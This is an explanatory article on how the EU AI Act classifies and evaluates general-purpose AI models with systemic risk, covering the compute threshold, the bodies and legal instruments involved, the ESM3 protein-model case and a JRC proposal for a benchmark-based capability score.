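# Who decides how the most advanced AI models are evaluated under the EU AI Act

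## What does the AI Act require of the most advanced models, and which bodies are involved?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as biometric identification, but one chapter covers the large underlying models that companies such as OpenAI and Google train once and then build into many products. The chapter's heaviest duties fall on providers of the most capable models. Among other things, they must evaluate their models by testing what they can do and what harm they could cause.

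Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No article or annex lists such protocols, and when the duty began to apply in August 2025, there was no European standard for testing these models that providers could follow. Somebody still had to write the protocols, and EU law divides that job among several bodies with quite different powers.

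### Which models, and which duties

*Article 3* of the AI Act, published on the European Commission's website, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

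High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold is relative, so it rises whenever someone releases a better model. On the wording alone, a model that once met the threshold could later fall below it.

A systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the firms that build on a model and their customers. The Act's heaviest duties apply to what it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short.

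The AI Act does not define "model evaluation". Article 3 originally had 68 definitions, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more, both about company size. "State of the art" is not on the list either. AI developers use "evaluation" for any systematic test of a model, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with scored answers), a trial in a simulated environment, or an attempt by experts to provoke dangerous behaviour.

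Article 55(1) puts four duties on providers of systemic-risk models, in addition to the duties of every general-purpose provider:

- (a) to evaluate the model by the state-of-the-art protocols and tools already quoted. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must document that testing as well as carry it out, and its purpose is to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
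- (b) to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- (c) to keep track of serious incidents and possible remedies, and to report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
- (d) to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

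Only point (a) sets a standard for the quality of testing. Article 53 also requires providers of ordinary general-purpose models to record their testing process and evaluation results in their technical documentation, but it does not require the evaluation to be good (Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Point (b) covers risks from development, which does not fit neatly with Article 2(8)'s exemption for research, testing and development before a model comes to market.

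Providers cannot easily avoid this classification by changing how they release a model. The Act covers companies outside the EU that place models on the EU market, and requires them to appoint a representative in the EU. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties, but not if they carry systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company has still placed its model on the market if it offers only a chatbot built on the model and does not release the model itself.

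### Three kinds of evaluation

The rules on these models provide for evaluation in three places, each for a different purpose. People easily mistake one for another, which causes much confusion about who decides what.

One kind of evaluation determines whether a model belongs to the systemic-risk class. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". This wording does not specify who makes the judgment. A recital in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble adds only that the tools and benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. In practice the Act relies heavily on a simpler proxy, the amount of computation used in training, and the Commission can also designate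 a model by decision.

Once a model is classified as having systemic risk, its provider evaluates it under Article 55 to determine what risks it poses and what the provider should do about them. The provider runs these tests or pays somebody else to run them.

The European Commission may also test a model itself, and its *Article 92* page lists two grounds for doing so. The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a warning from the Scientific Panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board. Article 92 does not oblige the Commission to test any advanced model.

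The same test result can matter a great deal for one of these purposes and hardly at all for another. A very high score on a mathematics benchmark may help to show that a model is among the most capable, but it doesn't show whether the provider's tests for risks such as help with biological weapons were any good. The meaning of "state of the art" also depends on the purpose. In Article 51 it refers to how capable models have become, since the classification thresholds have to keep up with them, while in Article 55 it refers to how good testing methods have become.

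### The bodies

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. Under Article 3, references to the AI Office count as references to the Commission, so the Office's powers legally belong to the Commission. The Omnibus added a requirement that the Office receive adequate resources for enforcement, subject to the normal budget procedure.

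Each member state has one representative on the AI Board, and one of these representatives chairs it. The AI Office attends without a vote, provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. The Board only advises, but the Commission must consult it before evaluating a model and must take "utmost account" of its opinion when assessing a code of practice.

The Scientific Panel is a group of independent experts who can send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, which the Act calls a qualified alert. The Commission can also appoint members of the Panel to evaluate models on its behalf.

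Providers are the companies or other bodies that develop a model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market under their own name, whether for money or for free. They have most of the practical knowledge about how to test their models, and they do the testing that Article 55 requires.

The European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are also involved. They are organisations outside the EU institutions where experts, many from industry, draft technical standards. The Commission can request a standard but does not write it.

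### The legal instruments

Five instruments under EU law can fill in the details of the Act. They differ in who makes them and how far they bind a provider.

| Instrument | Who makes it | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | The Commission; Parliament or Council can block it | Binding law that amends or supplements non-essential parts of the Act |
| Implementing act | The Commission, under the control of a committee of member states | Binding law on how to apply the Act |
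| Harmonised standard | The European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary; following it gives a legal presumption of compliance with the duties it covers |
| Code of practice | Independent experts and other participants, in a process that the AI Office organises | Voluntary; following it helps a provider to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
| Guideline | The Commission | Not binding on providers or courts; a public account of how the Commission reads the Act |

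A delegated act enters into force only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. The Commission can adopt delegated acts only under the provisions listed in Article 97. For general-purpose models, these provisions cover the classification thresholds and benchmarks, the criteria for designating a model, and the rules on documentation. Article 55, which contains the evaluation duty, is not listed, so the Commission can use a delegated act to change which models the duty covers but not to write the evaluation protocols it refers to.

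Draft implementing acts go through a committee of member-state representatives, which is separate from the AI Board and can block them. One such act, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), was adopted on 20 July 2026. It sets rules on the access a provider must give when the Commission evaluates a model, and on how independent experts are chosen. It does not cover providers' own evaluations. The Act allows the Commission to adopt common rules on Article 55 by implementing act, but only if there is no adequate code of practice.

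A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, unless somebody shows otherwise. Codes of practice grant no such presumption and have "limited legal effect", according to the preamble to the Omnibus. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". The relevant code is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025, whose Safety and Security chapter covers systemic-risk models.

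Guidelines have played a smaller part. *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, an overview by the law firm DLA Piper, lists five sets that the Commission issued between February 2025 and July 2026, one of them still a draft. None of the five is about methods of model evaluation. The set of 18 July 2025 concerns general-purpose models and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, covers matters such as who counts as a provider and what counts as placing a model on the market.

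### When the rules apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025 as the start of the duties for general-purpose models and 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. *Article 92* of the Act, which empowers the Commission to test models itself, also began to apply on 2 August 2026.

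For the year in between, providers had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues about how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and said it would continue or even intensify them after August 2026, and use its formal powers only when they are not enough.

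The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay does not affect systemic-risk models, because the Omnibus did not change Articles 51 to 55, Article 92 or the dates for general-purpose models.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* by the law firm Kennedys. Newer models must comply in full from the day of their release. In December 2026, a model may therefore have to comply while a similarly capable one released a few weeks earlier does not yet have to. The extra time matters less with each new generation of models, because it applies only to the older ones.

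## Who decides which models carry systemic risk?

Providers make the first decision by estimating how much computation they used to train a model, and they report the estimate to the Commission. Article 51(2) of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore carries systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission rules on any argument that a model above this threshold is an exception, and it can also designate models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

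A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. The threshold of 10^25 is ten million billion billion operations. The European Commission estimates that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros.

### Capability in law, compute in practice

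Point (a) of Article 51(1) covers models with high-impact capabilities, and the compute figure only creates a presumption that a model has them. Point (b) covers models that the Commission designates because their capabilities or impact are equivalent.

In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission tells providers of models below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training that it does not expect them to notify it or comply with the safety duties unless it has designated their model. A court could instead read point (a) literally. Under that reading, a model trained with far less compute could be in the class without anyone deciding that it belongs there, because it is as capable as the best models.

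The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that, until a delegated act adds other thresholds or benchmarks, a company must notify the Commission only if its model reaches the compute threshold or if it modifies someone else's high-impact model so heavily that it becomes the provider of the modified version. Article 51 mentions "indicators and benchmarks", but at present nobody has to run a benchmark to classify a model. Test results matter only if a provider contests the classification or the Commission considers designating a model.

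### Working out the number

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the guidelines give the usual approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations for each parameter and token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

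Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, gives the same figure, which is almost four times the threshold. The model would have crossed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would use about 6.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations and stay below the threshold.

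Providers can instead start from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed they actually achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Providers may estimate compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, but they must document their assumptions. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still be within the permitted error.

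Deciding which computation to include is harder. The Commission generally wants providers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it allows several exceptions.

| Providers must count | Providers may leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Model evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing) |
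| Generating artificial training data that is not public, including samples they then discard | Generating artificial data that is publicly accessible |
| The training behind any existing weights (learned parameter values) that they merge into the model or start from | Training a "parent" model whose abilities they distil into this one |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during training |
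| | Exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

Leaving out evaluations makes sense, because otherwise a provider that tested its model more thoroughly would move closer to the threshold. The exception for distillation is more awkward. In distillation, a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a stronger one. The new model can inherit much of the stronger one's ability, but the provider counts only the compute used to train the new model and to generate any private data for it. Compute is therefore a poor guide to the capabilities of distilled models, and the Commission would have to use its designation power to bring a very capable one into the class.

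The Commission counts everything a provider builds on the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider markets a later version under a new name. Compute used for later versions therefore counts toward the threshold, so a model can cross it after release. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute.

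The European Commission accepts that, because of this definition, a model released now may still get the extra time allowed for models that predate August 2025, if it descends from the same pre-training run as one of them. Outsiders may need unpublished training details to tell whether it does.

### Notification, argument and decision

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". Providers normally know this in advance because they reserve computing power long before a large run. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before pre-training begins, and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold. If it is not, they must keep monitoring their compute use during and after training.

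The notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* page, early notice lets the AI Office prepare for the model and lets the provider start talking to the Office. Early notice matters most for open-source models, because it may be harder to bring a model into compliance once anybody can download it.

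With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The Commission assesses the arguments and gives reasons for its decision. If it intends to reject them, it must first send the provider a draft decision and let the provider see the file and respond. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps.

A provider that contests the classification must still meet the duties for systemic-risk models in the meantime, including evaluating the model under Article 55. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, these duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the earlier information was wrong or seriously incomplete. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

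Providers of models that the Commission has designated can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. If the Commission maintains the designation, they must wait at least another six months before asking again. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model was classified through the compute threshold, although the Commission says it may consider information that such a provider submits after its notification.

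### Who chooses the tests in a dispute

A provider can try to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities because it does not match the most advanced models. Or it can concede that the model has these capabilities but argue that it still presents no systemic risk.

The second argument is hard to win because the Commission will not consider safety measures. A provider cannot avoid the classification by pointing to filters that block dangerous requests. In the Commission's view, the risk remains, and the filters are part of how the provider manages it under Article 55.

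The first argument depends on evidence about the model's capabilities, which the provider chooses. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should submit what they know about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission strongly advises them to add any other relevant information, such as the model's architecture, size, training data and techniques, the tools it will use and the length of text it can handle. The Commission does not name a benchmark or a score.

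A provider that wants to avoid the systemic-risk classification therefore has an incentive to pick tests on which its model does badly. The main protection is that the provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission asks whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption of systemic risk. It looks at how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, and it can weigh benchmark scores other than those the provider submitted.

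A provider that has not yet trained its model has no results to submit, so it submits a forecast, such as an extrapolation from smaller models. The Commission compares the forecast with the most advanced models at the time of notification. If the forecast is uncertain, the Commission may attach conditions for a later reassessment.

The first argument also becomes easier to make as the field advances. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 46 times the threshold. A provider whose new model used 1.1 × 10^25 can plausibly say that the model is far from the most advanced. If the threshold does not change, the Commission may have to consider many such requests one at a time, each with a different selection of tests.

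### The Commission's power to designate

If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model as required, the Commission can designate the model anyway and may fine the provider. It can also designate a model that never met the threshold if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models the presumption covers. In that case, the duties begin when the Commission informs the provider.

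The Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. Under Article 90, the Panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. Article 52(4) refers only to alerts about concrete risks, but this hardly limits the Commission, which can designate a model without an alert. The Commission also doesn't have to designate a model when it receives an alert. A pool of experts set up by its research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), has also advised it on classification.

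When the Commission considers whether a model is equivalent, it must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* page sets out:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
- (c) the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training;
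- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without extra training, how well it can learn new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it has access to;
- (f) whether it has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU;
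- (g) the number of registered end users.

The annex does not weight these criteria or set a minimum for any of them, and the preamble calls for an overall assessment. A model with 10,000 business users is presumed to meet the criterion on reach, but it is not automatically classified as carrying systemic risk.

Point (e) is the only part of the annex that covers evaluations. It does not name any benchmarks or specify who should run them. The Commission chooses the tests when it designates a model, and it must justify its decision. If a provider disputes the compute presumption, the provider makes the first choice of tests. The Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive under this criterion, which matters for AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

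Points (f) and (g) raise a different problem, because a widely used model need not be especially capable. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) argue in the JRC report *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that some risks, such as those from a model's biases, become systemic through wide use even if the model is far from the frontier. They define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, whether through an app or other software that calls on it. They propose a "reach trigger", with a threshold above which providers would have to report this number.

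This would measure actual exposure more closely than the annex does, because a single registered business user may be a shop with three employees or a bank with millions of customers. But a designation based on reach alone could be challenged. Article 51(1)(b) seems to allow it by referring to equivalent "capabilities or an impact", while Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The proposal by Fernandez Llorca and colleagues would complement, not replace, measures of capability and compute.

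### No public list so far

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but sets no date for the first version. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Commission has published the list or designated any model, though it has had the power to designate models since 2 August 2025.

A model above the threshold belongs to the systemic-risk class without any decision by the Commission, unless its provider successfully contests the classification. Models can therefore be in the class even though there is no list, but the public has no official way of knowing which ones are.

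The Commission's designation of ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 did not classify any of OpenAI's models under the AI Act, though news coverage can give that impression. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online services. A formal request for information from the AI Office does not classify a model either. The Office sent its first such requests to providers of general-purpose AI models on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

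Outsiders also make their own classifications. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reviews the training-data summaries that providers must publish. It treats two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, as systemic-risk models because of their size and their position at the frontier. This is a reasonable guess, but it has no legal effect, and an official list would have made it unnecessary.

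### A biology model outside the rules

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3's provider should have to assess and mitigate the risk of misuse for biological weapons, and that the current rules do not require this.

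They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective and that they have not tested them empirically. Other researchers they cite doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world risk.

Their legal argument is stronger. Only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model, so ESM3 has to pass that test before Annex XIII applies. Under the rough criterion in the Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, and the guidelines list models for "weather patterns or physical systems" among their examples of models that are too narrow to be general-purpose.

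The Act itself is less clear. Its preamble suggests that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences, which may mean that a model like ESM3 can qualify, but the phrase could instead refer to a language model that reads and writes such sequences.

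The compute figure in this argument looks like a mistake. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, ten times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. But the usual approximation, applied to the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens they report, gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of the threshold. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters.

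The difference matters because they are most concerned about the smallest version, which anybody can download. EvolutionaryScale offers the larger ones only through an interface with safety filters. If the approximation is right, the open version meets neither half of the criterion, so it would still fall short if the Commission removed the language requirement from the guidelines, one of the remedies they propose. The Commission would have to rely on an exception in the guidelines for models that miss the criterion but are unusually general. It might also have to deal with the Act's exemption for models developed solely for scientific research, although some of the ESM3 licences permit commercial use.

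Even then, ESM3 would be far below 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission would have to designate it. Qureshi and colleagues think the easiest short-term remedy is for the Commission to read "significant generality" broadly and designate the model under Article 51(1)(b), preferably while revising its guidelines. They also suggest amending the Act so that a model can carry systemic risk without being general-purpose, which only the EU's legislators could do. For now the Commission decides, and the main obstacle is its own non-binding interpretation of the law.

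### How many providers does the threshold cover?

The rules' drafters assumed that the heaviest duties would fall on only 5 to 15 providers. The European Commission has also said that "a handful" of companies develop models with systemic risk, but that this may change.

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models with at least 10^25 FLOP of training compute, from 12 developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral and China's ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu. Three generate video, and none is a biology model. The list ends around mid-2025, when the assumption about providers held, though not by a wide margin.

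These figures could be too low or too high. Many developers do not disclose their training compute, so Epoch often had to infer it from benchmark scores. When Epoch checked this method against known cases, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models might be above the threshold. But Epoch searched worldwide, and some developers on the list may not offer their models in the EU. Epoch also lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o, while the Commission would treat any of these that share a pre-training run as one model.

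The number of models has almost certainly grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, by the start of 2027. Its more cautious scenario gives about 10, and its more aggressive one about 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

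The number of providers will grow more slowly than the number of models, because the same few companies keep releasing large models. But only four more developers would take Epoch's count of 12 past 15, and that count did not yet include Chinese developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

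## Can the Commission change the threshold or add benchmarks?

The European Commission can change the compute threshold, or add benchmarks to it, by delegated act. This does not require a new law, but Parliament or the Council can block the change. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Commission has proposed or adopted such an act. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, a figure that dates from 2023.

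### What Article 51(3) allows

The European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds in Article 51(1) and (2) and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators", according to its consolidated text of Article 51(3). It must do so "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, which here means how capable the best models have become.

"Shall" suggests a duty, but "when necessary" lets the Commission judge when that duty arises, and the article sets no date. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that the Commission may choose when to adopt secondary rules if the basic law doesn't specify timing. It would therefore be hard to compel the Commission to act through the courts. Sweden won such a case in 2015, when the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt delegated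 acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but in that case the law had set a deadline.

The wording of Article 51(3) is odd in two ways. It refers to thresholds in paragraph 1, but the only number in the article is the compute threshold of 10^25 in paragraph 2. Perhaps the legislators regarded "high impact capabilities" as a threshold, in which case the Commission could put a number on it. The article also requires the Commission to supplement benchmarks, although the Act does not list any. This makes sense if benchmarks are meant to supplement the compute threshold, as the preamble envisages, rather than an existing list.

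The Commission seems to read its power broadly. In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, it wrote that it could adjust the threshold's value, add new thresholds, or both. It also ruled out updating them through the Code of Practice.

Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because computation becomes cheaper and more companies cross a fixed threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same capability with less computation, so a model below the threshold today may match one that was above it in 2023. Whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. If the threshold is meant to cover only the few most advanced models at any time, as the definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, it has to rise as those models advance, but if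 it is meant to cover every model capable enough to be dangerous, it should stay where it is or fall.

Article 52(4) gives the Commission a separate power to amend Annex XIII by specifying and updating its criteria for designating individual models. The Commission could use this power to name benchmarks and minimum scores under the criterion on evaluations, or to set a minimum number of end users. It is less clear whether the Commission could add a new criterion. Changing the annex would not automatically put any model in the systemic-risk class, because the Commission would still have to designate each model by decision.

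### How the Commission would adopt a change

Article 97 sets the same procedure for both powers. The legislators granted them for five years from 1 August 2024. The powers renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends, and either institution can revoke them at any time.

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state, but need not follow their advice. It then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council, which starts the objection period of three to six months. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. They can reject the act but not rewrite it. If both say early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner. Otherwise, an act adopted in December 2026 would take effect in March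 2027 at the earliest.

### Could a capability score replace compute?

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows legislators to delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law. The EU's Court of Justice treats an element as essential if it requires a political choice between conflicting interests. The court applied this test in 2012 to rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders.

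Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would almost certainly respect this limit, because the number is a technical stand-in for a class of models that the legislators defined themselves. Article 51(3)'s mention of the threshold is not enough on its own, since legislators cannot delegate an essential element.

A score based on benchmarks could be defended in the same way. The legislators made the political choice when they put the heaviest duties on models with high-impact capabilities, and test results measure capabilities more directly than compute does. The wording of the delegation is a bigger obstacle, because the Commission may "amend" thresholds but only "supplement" benchmarks. In 2016 the Court annulled a delegated act on transport funding because the Commission had amended the law when it had the power only to supplement it.

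Adding a benchmark score alongside the compute threshold looks fairly safe from legal challenge. Replacing the compute threshold with a score looks riskier, because it would change the kind of measure as well as its level, and a provider whose model was newly covered could ask a court to annul the rule. The Commission would also have a weak legal case if it chose a cut-off to spare particular companies, because Article 51(3) allows changes only to reflect the state of the art.

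### The proposal for a capability score

The JRC, the Commission's research service, has published a detailed method for such a score in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). The paper came out of the JRC's pool of 15 outside experts and does not represent the Commission's position. It leaves open whether the method would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

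Their method relies on the fact that models that do well on one general test tend to do well on others. They borrow the technique from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), who found that three factors explained about 97% of the variation in language models' benchmark results. A regulator can therefore combine many test scores into one number without losing much information.

Hobbhahn and colleagues want tests that are widely accepted, measure general abilities and are publicly available. The best models should not already be close to full marks. A test should also be cheap, which they take to mean roughly $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's time at most. They suggest six:

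- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions with ten possible answers each;
- GPQA-diamond, questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a mathematics test;
- HumanEval, a set of programming tasks;
- SWE-Bench-verified, which tests whether an AI agent can fix problems in real software;
- MLE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning engineering.

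To keep costs down, they would use only part of the two agent tests, such as 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-verified. Their worked example omits both and applies the other four to 33 models.

They first put the four tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread. They then use principal components analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the results that varies most across the 33 models, and interpret that sum as general capability. The formula uses test results written as fractions, so that 73.5% becomes 0.735. It multiplies the result on GPQA-diamond by 3.27, on MMLU-Pro by 2.60, on MATH-level-5 by 2.30 and on HumanEval by 1.98, then adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

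The cut-off is the score of a reference model, and for illustration they used OpenAI's GPT-4o:

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

With unrounded weights the result is 0.99. Any model with at least that score would count as having high-impact capabilities.

This single number captured 69% of the variation among the 33 models, so it misses much of what makes a model unusual. A model with exceptional knowledge of biology but ordinary skill at mathematics and coding could score below the cut-off. Once the tests are on a common scale, each contributes between 23% and 26% of the total weight, so a simple average would rank the models in much the same way as the statistical method does. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version of this kind, in which the authority could set the weights itself.

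### How the reference model decides who is covered

The choice of reference model matters far more than the weights. In an invented example with five models and three tests, the weights are 0.4 for knowledge, 0.3 for mathematics and 0.3 for coding. Model A's score is 0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.3 × 80 = 85.5.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Score | In the class if D is the reference | In the class if B is the reference |
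|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 80 | 85.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 80 | 80 | 70 | 77.0 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 85 | 60 | 75 | 74.5 | Yes | No |
| D | 70 | 70 | 60 | 67.0 | Yes | No |
| E | 60 | 50 | 40 | 51.0 | No | No |

Moving the reference from D to B halves the number of models in the class, even though the models and tests stay the same. The weights can still affect whether a model close to the threshold is in the class. With weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, C would score 79.5 and B would stay at 77.0, so C would be in the class even with B as the reference.

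With the real data, too, the result depends on the reference model. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o. If the reference were OpenAI's o1-preview, only o1-preview and o3-mini would remain. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and add that o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. They leave the choice to the enforcement authority, based on "legal, policy and risk considerations". Their method ranks models but doesn't determine how far down the ranking the heaviest duties should apply.

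A capability score would also cover different models from the compute threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was trained with almost four times the threshold compute but scores only 0.52, so it would drop out if GPT-4o were the reference. DeepSeek-V3 scores 1.83 and would be included, although DeepSeek's figures (37 billion parameters in use at a time and 14.8 trillion training tokens) imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a third of the threshold. The best argument for a capability score is that a compute threshold misses models that their developers trained efficiently.

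### Running the tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing models in stages, so that weaker models skip most of the tests. A provider would first run MMLU-Pro and stop if its model scored below 65%. Otherwise, it would run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and continue to the remaining tests only if the model scored at least 40% and 45% respectively. They stress that these percentages are illustrative.

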